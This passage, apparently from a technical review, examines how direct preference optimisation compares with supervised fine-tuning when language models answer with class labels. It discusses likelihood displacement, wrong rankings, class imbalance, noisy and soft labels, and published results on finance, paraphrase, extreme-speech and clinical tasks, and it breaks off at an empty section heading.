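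Their experiment shows a related problem in a task with one correct answer. They sampled 500 responses to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used the five most probable correct responses as chosen and five wrong ones as rejected, but left out the model's most probable response, which was also wrong. DPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the omitted response. An error that never appears as a rejected response can therefore become more probable even when the correct answer doesn't lose probability.

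To counter both problems, Jian and colleagues proposed stable preference optimisation (SPO), which combines SFT and DPO in a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside the other. The inner problem minimises the SFT loss on correct responses. The outer problem minimises the DPO loss while keeping the SFT loss near its minimum. SPO also adds a penalty when the rejected response's gradient is longer than the chosen one's, because the chosen response is certain to gain probability when its own gradient is longer. In practice, the inner optimisation adjusts the model's main weights, and the outer one also trains LoRA adapters, small matrices added to those weights.

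They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 5.1 |
| SFT | 44.3 | 50.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| SFT, then SPO | 49.3 | 54.4 |

The smaller model lost all of its gain from SFT after DPO. SPO improved on SFT by 5.0 and 3.9 points, but it also continues SFT on correct solutions throughout, so the nested structure may not explain the improvement.

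The probability lost by the correct answer may also go to responses with a similar meaning. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one gradient step on a single pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, while an unrelated response hardly changed. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests it as a possible cause of displacement. For a classifier, spillover onto a synonym of the correct label would be harmless if the scoring accepts the synonym.

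*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that displacement can be part of successful learning. If many different qualities make a response good, learning them should spread probability over more responses, and the chosen responses lose probability because they started near the peaks of the distribution. Squeezing would have the opposite effect, making the distribution more peaked. The argument does not justify displacement in classification, where only one label is correct and there are no other correct answers to spread probability over.

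### When the fall changes the answer

Razin and colleagues note that if few responses are correct, almost any likelihood displacement is harmful. They also cite reports of DPO lowering scores in mathematics and reasoning. For a task with a fixed list of labels, the outcome also depends on the method used to read the model's answer.

In the opening example, the reference model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the wrong label and 0.2 to the correct one, while the trained model assigns 0.05 to the wrong label and 0.1 to the correct one. If the task has only these two labels and the test compares their probabilities, DPO corrects the answer while halving the correct label's probability. If the model generates free text or chooses from more labels, the result depends on how the remaining 0.85 of the probability is distributed.

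| Where most of the 0.85 lies | Test compares all listed labels | Model writes its most probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another spelling of the correct label | Correct | Correct if scoring ignores case and spaces |
| The start of an explanation | Correct | Depends on the label that follows |
| A third label on the list | Wrong | Wrong |
| Many tokens, each below 0.1 | Correct | Correct |

If the model in the last row sampled at random instead of taking the most probable token, it would usually write something other than the correct label.

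In the one-token experiments of Razin and colleagues, the chosen token often lost probability but remained more probable than the rejected one. In such cases, a test comparing only those two tokens would have scored the model as correct even while it was writing something else. A developer can check for this by summing the probabilities of all permitted labels at the answer position before and after DPO. If the total has fallen sharply, a test that compares only those labels may overstate how well the model does when it writes freely.

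This check is not possible when answers include reasoning, because there is no fixed list of permitted arguments. The log-probability of a particular correct solution can fall by dozens of units either because the model now words the solution differently or because it now makes a mistake. Distinguishing these two causes requires sampling new solutions from the model and scoring their final labels.

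## Experiments on wrong rankings that training leaves in place

The DPO loss can fall a long way before a classifier corrects the items it used to get wrong. Suppose a task has two labels, and the reference model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 and the wrong label 0.9. If DPO raises the correct label to 0.3, the margin is 1.35. With beta at 1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.231, but the model still gives the wrong answer because that label has a probability of 0.7.

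Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, studied how often training leaves wrong rankings in place. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Accuracy computed from implicit rewards is more lenient, because it counts a pair as correct if the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are higher than under the reference model, even if the trained model still gives the rejected response a higher probability.

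### Ranking accuracy before and after preference training

Chen and colleagues tested open models, from GPT-2 to models with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs from each of several preference datasets. On the test set of Anthropic's helpfulness data, every model ranked between 45.5% and 46.7% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Two of the model families have versions from before and after DPO, and accuracy on AlpacaFarm hardly differs between those versions.

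| Model | Ranking accuracy before DPO | After DPO | Corrected for length, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | 41.9% | 42.1% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| Zephyr 7B | 41.5% | 42.1% | 54.5% | 54.3% |

Length probably explains most of the scores below 50%. The chosen response is usually the longer one, and every extra token lowers a response's probability.

DPO training ends far from the minimum of its loss, where ranking accuracy would be much higher. Chen and colleagues computed the accuracy at that minimum using AlpacaFarm, which records several annotators' votes on each pair, so they could estimate how strongly people prefer the chosen response. For both DPO models, the median accuracy over beta values from 0.01 to 10 was 99%.

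SFT on the chosen responses didn't raise ranking accuracy significantly either. Chen and colleagues point out that this training gives the model no information about how the chosen and rejected responses compare. That explanation doesn't apply to classification labels, because SFT on the correct label also lowers the probability of the wrong ones.

### What happens to pairs that start wrong

To follow individual pairs, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's data, using three random seeds for each model. They divided 1,000 training pairs into four groups by whether the reference model and the current model each ranked the pair correctly.

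The loss fell and the margin grew in every group except the pairs whose ranking had changed from right to wrong. But in the Pythia run described in most detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that were ranked incorrectly at the start were ranked correctly when validation loss was lowest. DPO had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

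All these runs used one dataset, whose preferences are hard to predict. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) trained five small reward models on Anthropic's data, which agreed with only 67% of the test labels on average. Some of the pairs that DPO left wrongly ranked probably have no clear winner. Gold labels in a well-annotated classification dataset should be more consistent.

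*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) responded to the finding by reducing the weight of pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly. This raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7%. Increasing the weight of those pairs did worse than ordinary DPO. The training data were open-ended answers ranked by other models, so a pair could stay wrongly ranked because the judgement was doubtful. When labels are reliable, training needs to fix the items the model gets wrong, so reducing their weight could do harm.

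### The loss at which a pair flips

Let $c$ be the reference model's log-odds of the rejected response over the chosen one. After training, the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are $m - c$, so the ranking becomes correct when the margin $m$ exceeds $c$. Because the loss falls as the margin grows, this is equivalent to

$$-\log \sigma(\beta m) < -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

The table shows how far the loss has to fall from its starting value of 0.693 before a wrong pair flips.

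| Reference probability, correct / wrong | $c$ | Loss at the flip, beta 0.1 | Loss at the flip, beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.589 | 0.105 |
| 0.00005 / 0.99995 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.00005 |

The model has to change by the same amount at both betas. In the second row, for example, the odds of the correct label have to rise ninefold. Beta determines how much of the push remains when the pair is about to flip. For this pair, the push has fallen to 20% of its initial size with beta at 1, but only to 89% with beta at 0.1. A low beta therefore makes confident errors easier to correct, if training continues long enough.

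In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the term "premature satisfaction" for the gradient shrinking before the model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. In their example, the reference model's log-odds for the chosen response are −3, the trained model's are −1, and beta is 1. The weighting factor in the gradient has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, although the trained model still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. A better reference model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On UltraFeedback, even a reference model already trained on preferences gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs.

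Their remedy, HyPO, replaces the reference model's log-odds with zero whenever they favour the rejected response. With two labels and beta at 1, HyPO would therefore apply an SFT loss, cross-entropy on the probability renormalised over the two labels, to exactly the items that the reference model gets wrong.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the response the reference model gives when it always picks the most probable token. The penalty applies only while the trained model ranks the preference pair wrongly. In a two-label task, that response would normally be the rejected label, which DPO already pushes down. With more labels, it could be a wrong label outside the pair.

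### Long responses and short labels

A large difference in length between the two responses can make $c$ very large. In one of the hardest pairs that Chen and colleagues list, the chosen response is a long paragraph of advice about VPN services and the rejected one is "You're welcome." For this pair $c$ is about 458, so with beta at 0.1 the ranking would flip only if the loss fell to about $10^{-20}$. The pair's average loss after training was 3.05, well above the starting value, so training moved it in the wrong direction.

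Long responses also have more tokens whose probabilities can change, but the training signal fades at the same total margin whatever the length. The tolerance that Kruzhilov fitted implies a maximum margin of about 51 when beta is 0.1. This is enough to flip a pair with $c$ at 10 but far too small for one with $c$ at 458.

For a two-label task with one-token labels, $c$ reaches 10 only when the reference model gives the wrong label 99.995% of the probability. DPO should therefore be able to correct most label errors. But a small $c$ doesn't guarantee that training will flip the ranking. One pair that Chen and colleagues class as easy to flip had a $c$ of 0.26, and its average loss after training was 0.86.

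*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* provides some evidence from multiple-choice questions. It reports training Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, using the correct answer as the chosen response and a wrong answer as the rejected one. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 46.6%. If both scores cover the same questions, DPO corrected more than a quarter of the model's errors, a much larger share than in the dialogue experiments. However, the comparison includes no SFT run, and the original model scored at chance on engineering questions, so part of the gain may come from learning the answer format.

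When a task has only two labels, reversing a wrong ranking also corrects the answer, but with more labels the correct one has to rank above all the others. When answers include reasoning, the ranking of two fixed texts matters less, because the model writes its own reasoning when it is used. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, rose together early in training. As the model moved farther from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

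### When a model can't fit every preference

More training doesn't always correct a wrong ranking. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO can rank the wrong response higher even with unlimited data, accurate preferences and a loss at its minimum, because a real network can represent only some reward functions.

The example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Lowering $\theta$ makes the best response, the second, more probable. But the model can fit a preference for the first response over the third only by raising $\theta$. The result therefore depends on how many comparisons of each kind the dataset contains.

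| Method | Comparisons (1 with 2, 2 with 3, 1 with 3) | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| AuxDPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

With unequal counts, DPO made the best response the least probable. IPO and DPO-Positive also reversed the order, though they changed the model less.

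AuxDPO, the method proposed in the paper, adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma(\beta m + \delta_w - \delta_l)$$

The adjustments alone could make this loss small without improving the model, so AuxDPO adds a penalty that keeps the average of $\delta(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ close to zero. To a first approximation, adjustments that satisfy this condition don't change the best policy in the original reinforcement learning problem.

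In the example, the condition requires the first two responses to have the same $\delta$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\theta = -0.5$, the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, up to a shared constant. Adding 1.5 to the first two gives the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model then fits every comparison exactly, so the number of comparisons of each kind no longer matters.

On MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO reached 52.0%, compared with 46.6% for DPO. It also nearly tripled memory use on most of the GPUs.

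### Unequal pair counts and rare classes

Pair counts in a labelled dataset are unequal whenever one class is more common than another. The AuxDPO experiments don't test class imbalance, so the effect described here is an inference from the same argument.

Suppose 90% of items have the label A and 10% have the label B. The reference model labels every item correctly, with log-odds of 2 for the correct label. Suppose training can only add the same number, $b$, to the log-odds of A on every item. Pairs that prefer A then have a margin of $b$, and pairs that prefer B have a margin of $-b$.

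The DPO loss is lowest when $b$ is $2.2/\beta$. When $\beta$ is 1, the shift of 2.2 exceeds the reference model's log-odds of 2 for B, so the model answers A on every item. Training lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.325, but it also lowers accuracy from 100% to 90% and the F1 of the rare class to zero.

SFT with the same restriction would stop at a shift of about 1.3, which leaves every answer correct. Its loss depends on the probabilities themselves, so it rises sharply as the B items get close to being answered wrongly. The DPO loss is no lower for answers that were already correct before training.

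Giving each pair that prefers B nine times the weight would remove the shift. A real network can tell many A items from B items by their content, which should weaken the effect. Still, a developer who trains on imbalanced classes should check the recall of the rare class separately, because a problem like this would be hard to see in the loss or overall accuracy.

### Mislabelled examples

If an annotator marks an obvious entailment as neutral, similar items with correct labels train the model towards entailment, so the mislabelled pair's margin becomes negative and its weight in the gradient rises. The effect is strong when beta is 1, but when beta is 0.1, a pair with a margin of −3 has only 1.3 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 3. Houliston and colleagues argue that this weighting makes DPO sensitive to wrong labels. Cross-entropy has a similar weakness, since its gradient grows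 as the recorded label becomes less probable.

To reduce the influence of doubtful pairs, they measured uncertainty by the disagreement among their five reward models. Their best method multiplies each implicit reward by a factor that grows with the response's uncertainty. This is equivalent to giving uncertain responses a higher beta, so with plain gradient descent these responses produce larger updates at first, but the updates shrink sooner.

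The method was tested on GPT-2 Medium with Anthropic's data. The average reward of the model's answers was −0.026 after SFT, −0.001 after DPO and 0.099 with the best penalty. On the 50 prompts with the most uncertain responses, the average was −0.271 after DPO, slightly below SFT, and −0.069 with the best penalty. The evidence is weak because the same reward models supplied the uncertainties and graded the answers.

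Some wrong labels are impossible to detect from the data. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives suspicious pairs less weight and tests this on simulated preferences with known errors. Its detection rate approached 100% as the reversed preferences became more clear-cut, but no method could correct reversals when the original preference was slight. By analogy, a method of this kind might catch an obvious entailment labelled "contradiction", but not a swap between "entailment" and "neutral" on a borderline item.

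*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each pair is correct, reversed or tied, and its experiments deliberately reverse some preferences in real data to see whether the method finds them. The remaining pairs may contain natural annotation errors, so a pair that the method seems to flag by mistake may really be mislabelled.

### Soft labels

If several people have annotated each item, training can use their votes instead of a single gold label. Conservative DPO (cDPO) does this with a soft label $\hat p$, the estimated probability that the chosen response is better:

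$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -\hat p \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-\hat p)\log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

The cDPO loss has a finite optimum when it uses the votes, which it lacks with a gold label. But SFT can use the votes too. When there are two labels, beta is 1 and the reference model gives both labels equal probability, the cDPO loss is cross-entropy with the vote shares as targets.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes GDPO, which multiplies the margin by $2\hat p - 1$ inside the ordinary DPO loss. A pair with evenly split votes ($\hat p = 0.5$) has no effect on training, whereas cDPO would pull its margin back to zero. For any $\hat p$ above 0.5, the GDPO loss has no finite optimal margin, so training still pushes the margins of doubtful pairs up, but more weakly.

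In the experiments, a small PaLM 2 model was trained to write plans for everyday tasks, such as going to see a film. A larger PaLM 2 model supplied the soft labels and judged the results. The model trained with DPO won 66.2% of comparisons against GPT-4's plans, the one trained with cDPO won 35.7%, and the one trained with GDPO won 72.4%.

The order changed when the implicit rewards were used to predict which of two existing plans the judge preferred, and cDPO was the most accurate on average. According to *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, this is because cDPO fits the preference data closely, while text generation uses the model's most probable output, which may be common in the data without being good. The difference between common and good outputs should matter less in classification, where the label most annotators choose is usually correct by definition.

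DPO's accuracy at predicting the judge's preferences depended heavily on where the plans came from. It was 94.0% on pairs like those in training, which compared a human-written plan with one by the larger PaLM 2 model. It fell to 61.6% when GPT-4 plans replaced the human ones, and to 66.3% with GPT-3.5 plans. The implicit reward may partly reflect a plan's source instead of its quality. Label-only answers avoid this problem because the same few labels appear in training and testing. But a model trained on reasoned answers from one source could also be less accurate at judging reasoning from another.

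## Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning when the model answers with a label alone

For label-only answers, the DPO loss and cross-entropy are nearly the same, because SFT already lowers the probability of the wrong labels. There is therefore little theoretical reason to expect DPO to produce a more accurate classifier. Published results only partly agree. DPO gained little or nothing over SFT in detecting paraphrases, classifying extreme speech and detecting urinary infections, but it did clearly better on patient messages and financial news.

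Some researchers trained one model with SFT and another with DPO. Others ran DPO on a model already trained with SFT, which gave the DPO model extra training.

### DPO instead of SFT

An early comparison used practice questions for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, each with three options. In *THaLLE*, KBTG Labs (2024) fine-tuned two instruction-following models on about 9,400 questions from 2009 to 2019. For DPO, the team sampled wrong answers from the model and forced it to produce any wrong option that sampling had missed, so every question had two rejected answers. The team measured accuracy on 887 questions from 2020.

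| Model | No fine-tuning | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 54.2% | 57.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.4% | 66.8% | 58.9% |

SFT also beat DPO for both models on two further tests, of 360 and 1,032 questions. The training answers included reasons, some before the option and some after it, so the comparison is not strictly label-only. When the option came first, the model had to produce it before giving any reasons, much as in a label-only answer. KBTG Labs had also tried SFT on the correct option alone, which made the models perform worse than before fine-tuning.

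In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang compared SFT and DPO on a two-label task, deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They trained GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 283,011 question pairs, with the wrong label as the rejected response for DPO. A linear layer on top of the model returned one logit per label, so no probability could go to other text. Accuracy on 40,430 validation pairs was 89.87% for SFT and 89.46% for DPO alone, a difference of about 166 pairs. Each figure is from the best epoch of a single run, and Feng and Yang chose that epoch using the same validation data.

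The strongest result for DPO comes from financial sentiment. In *FinDPO*, Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to label texts as positive, negative or neutral. They used 80% of 32,970 labelled items for training and the rest for testing. The rejected response was the original model's prediction if that was wrong, and otherwise a randomly chosen wrong label. They compared five epochs of DPO with an SFT version of the same model. The scores are weighted F1, which averages F1 over the classes in proportion to their size.

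| Dataset | Items | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank, labelled by experts | 4,840 | 0.829 | 0.865 |
| Financial tweets | 11,930 | 0.850 | 0.872 |
| News articles, labelled by a GPT model | 16,200 | 0.708 | 0.833 |

Across all three datasets, the published average is 0.771 for SFT and 0.846 for DPO. Most of the difference comes from the news articles, where DPO gained 12.5 points. On the other two datasets, it gained 3.6 and 2.2 points.

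Iacovides and colleagues argue that DPO generalises better to unseen texts because it explicitly penalises wrong labels. But the test texts came from the same three datasets as the training texts, so the comparison doesn't test generalisation to new kinds of text. The paper gives the training settings for DPO but not for SFT, so readers can't tell whether the SFT run was as well tuned. An older SFT model, FinGPT v3.3, scored higher than the DPO model on the PhraseBank (0.879) and the tweets (0.903). In a simulated trading strategy, the DPO model earned far higher returns than earlier sentiment models, but the simulation left out the SFT version, so it can't show what DPO contributed.

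Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B both ways on four tasks with fixed answers, mainly to study its confidence.

### A DPO loss without a reference model

The paraphrase experiment may be even closer to SFT than its name suggests. The loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference model, and neither do their lists of training settings. With one logit $z$ per label, the softmax denominator cancels and the printed loss becomes

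$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]\big) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[z_w - z_l]\big)$$

With two labels and beta at 1, the printed formula is exactly cross-entropy. With any other beta, it is cross-entropy after multiplying both logits by beta. Feng and Yang set beta to 0.2, so the model can reach the same loss by learning logits five times as large, which doesn't change its answers. If their code follows the formula, their DPO-only run was SFT on rescaled logits. In that case, the two accuracies should be close, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary DPO.

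A reference model would probably have changed that run very little, because the newly attached linear layer contains no information about the labels before training. A reference model would matter more after SFT. Suppose the SFT model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one item and 0.1 on another. The table shows the first push on the correct label's logit for each item.

| Loss | Correct label at 0.9 | Correct label at 0.1 |
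|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Printed loss, beta 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| DPO with a reference model, beta 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The SFT gradient is nine times as large for the item the model gets wrong as for the item it gets right. With the loss as printed, the ratio is about 1.6, and with ordinary DPO the two gradients are equal at the start of training.

### Small or no gains after SFT

Feng and Yang also ran their DPO loss after SFT. When they started from the best SFT model, accuracy rose from 89.87% to 90.05%, or about 73 more correct answers on the 40,430 question pairs. When they started from an earlier SFT model, accuracy reached 89.77% after three epochs.

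Their sweep over beta, which also started from the best SFT model, gave 89.72% at 0.1, 89.75% at 0.2 and 89.69% at 0.5. Beta hardly mattered, and all three results are slightly below SFT alone. The run that reached 90.05% used the same learning rate as the sweep and a beta of 0.2, yet it scored 0.30 points higher than the sweep's run at that beta. This difference is larger than DPO's apparent gain of 0.18 points over SFT. The sweep may have run for fewer epochs, but without repeated runs there is no way to tell whether the gain is due to chance.

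Other choices in the study made a larger difference. When the researchers trained only LoRA adapters instead of all the model's weights, SFT reached 87.70% and DPO raised this to 88.48%. With 2,830 training pairs instead of 283,011, SFT reached only 78.7%.

DPO did slightly worse than SFT on Mahajan and Rangaswamy's extreme-speech task, which is to classify social media posts from India as derogatory (uncivil or offensive), exclusionary (shutting out a group) or dangerous (could lead to violence). Mahajan and Rangaswamy fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,156 posts, ran DPO on another 790 with the most probable wrong class as the rejected label, and tested on 987.

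| Class | F1 after SFT | F1 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 74.85 | 75.02 |
| Exclusionary | 52.37 | 50.19 |
| Dangerous | 81.33 | 80.00 |
| Macro F1 | 69.52 | 68.40 |

The design favoured DPO, since the DPO model had seen a quarter more labelled posts than the SFT model. The fall of 1.1 points could still be due to chance. An accuracy of about 70% on 987 posts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and Mahajan and Rangaswamy report no significance test. But the result makes a large benefit from DPO unlikely in this setting. Mahajan and Rangaswamy conclude that DPO suits style and preferences better than classification.

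Performance fell most on the exclusionary class, which was the hardest for the model. Fixed pairs that always reject the most probable wrong class can favour a class that is seldom rejected, as the earlier calculation with three labels showed. F1 scores don't show whether this happened, because they combine precision and recall.

### Clinical labels

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO on several medical tasks, using Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. For each task, they trained SFT models with four learning rates, selected the best on a development set, and ran DPO from that model on the same training examples. They also tried DPO beta values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but the article doesn't state which performed best.

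In the simplest task, the model read a short case and decided whether the patient had a urinary tract infection. Under an explicit rule, an infection required both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. GPT-4 wrote the cases, physicians corrected them, and 300 of them were used for training.

The triage tasks used real messages from patients at Stanford clinics, 1,300 of them for training. One model classified messages by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply, and another by whether they were urgent. A single physician labelled the messages, and the researchers left out ambiguous ones.

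The preprint, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), includes a task that the journal article leaves out. The model had to choose among three causes of low blood sodium. All 1,200 cases were worded identically except for three laboratory values.

Each of these tasks had 200 test examples. The P values for DPO against SFT come from McNemar's test, which counts the examples that only one of the two models gets right. Because the journal article tests five tasks, it treats only P values below 0.01 as significant.

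| Task | Model | No fine-tuning | SFT | SFT, then DPO | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection | Llama3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Urinary infection | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | >0.99 |
| Who should reply | Llama3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | <0.001 |
| Who should reply | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.66 | <0.001 |
| Urgency | Llama3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | <0.001 |
| Urgency | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | >0.99 |
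| Cause of low sodium | Llama3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Cause of low sodium | Mistral | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 | >0.99 |

(The journal's abstract gives 0.52 instead of 0.58 for Mistral's SFT score on who should reply.)

DPO made a large difference in three of the four triage comparisons and no difference on the infection task. Neither method worked on the sodium task. Its three causes were equally common, so a model that always named the same cause would score a macro F1 of 0.17, which is close to most of the scores in the last two rows.

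DPO also took longer to train. On one GPU, 1,000 steps for the infection task took about 20 minutes with SFT and 50 minutes with DPO.

### Choosing between two descriptions

The gains are smaller in a task where the model acts as a judge. In *Learning to Prefer Reliably*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a video and two written descriptions of a person's emotional state, and the model answered with the label of the better description. The correct label was the chosen response and the other label was the rejected one. Every training comparison appeared twice, once with the descriptions in each order, so that the model couldn't succeed by favouring the first position.

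The original data had 1,618 human comparisons. Huang and colleagues added 2,908 in which an AI model had inserted an error into the better description, such as the wrong emotion or an exaggerated intensity. They trained LoRA adapters for three models and report weighted F1 on 563 human comparisons.

| Model | Training data | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, 8B | Original | 60.79 | 60.74 |
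| MiniCPM-o 2.6, 8B | With planted errors | 71.90 | 73.89 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 7B | Original | 77.08 | 77.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 7B | With planted errors | 77.15 | 78.29 |
| Qwen3-Omni, 30B | Original | 75.65 | 77.78 |
| Qwen3-Omni, 30B | With planted errors | 76.56 | 79.04 |

The largest gain, 2.48 points, corresponds to about 14 of the 563 comparisons, and the paper reports no significance tests. A small real effect is plausible because five of the six changes are positive.

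The effect on Qwen3-Omni was clearer when one description contained a planted error. After training on the original data, its average score on 944 such comparisons was 68.28 with SFT and 75.03 with DPO. With DPO, it also chose the same description after the two swapped places in 66.2% of cases, compared with 56.5% with SFT. MiniCPM-o, trained on the same data, did not improve on either measure with DPO.

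Validation gains did not always carry over to new data. When the training data included planted errors, SFT and DPO together raised MiniCPM-o's validation score from 61.53 to 73.89. On the competition's official test data, the fine-tuned model averaged 75.92, slightly below the 76.73 it scored without any fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues report no official test results for SFT alone, so DPO's contribution to the test score is unknown.

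### Pairs that contain more than a label

Savage and colleagues also tested diagnosis and treatment questions from medical licensing exams. They removed the answer options from the prompt, so the model had to write a short answer. The correct option was the chosen response, and a wrong option drawn at random was the rejected one. They trained the model on 4,095 questions, and physicians graded its answers to 410 test questions.

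| Model | No fine-tuning | SFT | SFT, then DPO | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 7% | 28% | 36% | 0.003 |
| Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% | 0.004 |

In this task, a rejected answer can give the model new information. Exam writers choose wrong options that a weak candidate would find plausible, and the prompt no longer lists them. SFT trains only on the correct diagnosis, while DPO also uses the tempting wrong one and lowers its probability. The argument that DPO benefits from seeing mistakes is therefore stronger here than for triage, where there are only two labels and the correct one already determines the wrong one.

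DPO can also reduce performance when the preference pairs don't match the answer format. Gupta and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen2.5-7B to label posts as polarising or not, without reasoning, then ran DPO on pairs whose responses contained a structured rationale and a label. On 1,452 test posts, macro F1 fell from 0.781 to 0.699 and accuracy from 79.2% to 72.0%, or about 105 more errors. Label-only pairs might not have had this effect, since the SFT stage had never used the rationale format.

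*SMARTER* (2025) reports the opposite result in a setting where the model also writes explanations. DPO on self-generated data for hate-speech detection, with few labelled posts, raised macro F1 by up to 14.5% for a Llama model and 25% for the older T5. The explanations add training text beyond the labels, so these gains don't show that label-only pairs would help.

### Does DPO teach deeper comprehension?

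Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple "word-association" reasoning, while DPO teaches more complex patterns because it contrasts good and bad answers. This would explain why DPO helped a lot with triage but not with the infection task, which has an explicit rule.

The infection task is a poor test of the idea because SFT had already reached 0.98, leaving DPO almost no room to improve. The sodium task is a better test because identical wording makes word association useless, so the model has to interpret the numbers. DPO should have had a clear advantage there, but its only improvement, from 0.18 to 0.27, was not significant.

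The triage results also don't fit well with the idea that contrast between answers teaches the criteria for urgency. Llama3 and Mistral learned to judge urgency from the same messages and labels, but only Llama3 improved with DPO. However, Mistral had less to gain because it started from a higher score, 0.88 before any fine-tuning.

Paraphrase detection also requires more than matching words. In one error that Feng and Yang describe, the model treated two questions about Quora users as equivalent because they shared a topic and vocabulary, although their meanings differed. DPO alone was no better than SFT on this task.

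There is also the theoretical objection that the rejected label adds no information in a two-label task, so any advantage of DPO in triage must come from how it uses the labels during training.

### Could more SFT have produced the same gains?

In the clinical study, the DPO model was trained on the same examples again after SFT. Neither Savage and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report a control in which SFT continues for the same number of steps. Extra training could therefore account for some or all of the gains in both studies.

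Some evidence counts against this explanation. Savage and colleagues ran SFT until the validation error levelled off, so further steps with the same settings might not have helped. In the paraphrase experiment, the best SFT result came at the ninth of ten epochs, which suggests that more SFT would have added little there.

The model seems to have learned much less from SFT on the triage messages than it could have from the labels. SFT didn't significantly improve on the original model in any of the four triage comparisons, but DPO then raised three of the four scores using the same messages and labels.

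One reason may be that some SFT code also trains the model to predict the prompt, while DPO uses only the probability of the response given the prompt. If a message and its instructions take 199 tokens and the label takes one, the label accounts for only one of the 200 terms in the SFT loss. The validation error could level off because the model has stopped improving at predicting patients' messages, even if its label predictions could still improve a lot.

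Gupta and colleagues trained their label-only model on the prompt as well as the label. *THaLLE* reports that leaving the prompt out of the SFT loss notably improved results. The methods sections of both versions of the clinical study don't specify whether the SFT loss included the prompt, so this is only a possible explanation for the weak SFT results.

The DPO search also covered twelve combinations of four learning rates and three values of beta, while the SFT search covered only four settings. Part of DPO's advantage may come from this wider search, but that doesn't invalidate the gains, because the final comparison used separate test data.

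A fair control would continue SFT from the same checkpoint on the labels alone, with as many steps and as many settings as DPO.

### What separates the gains from the null results

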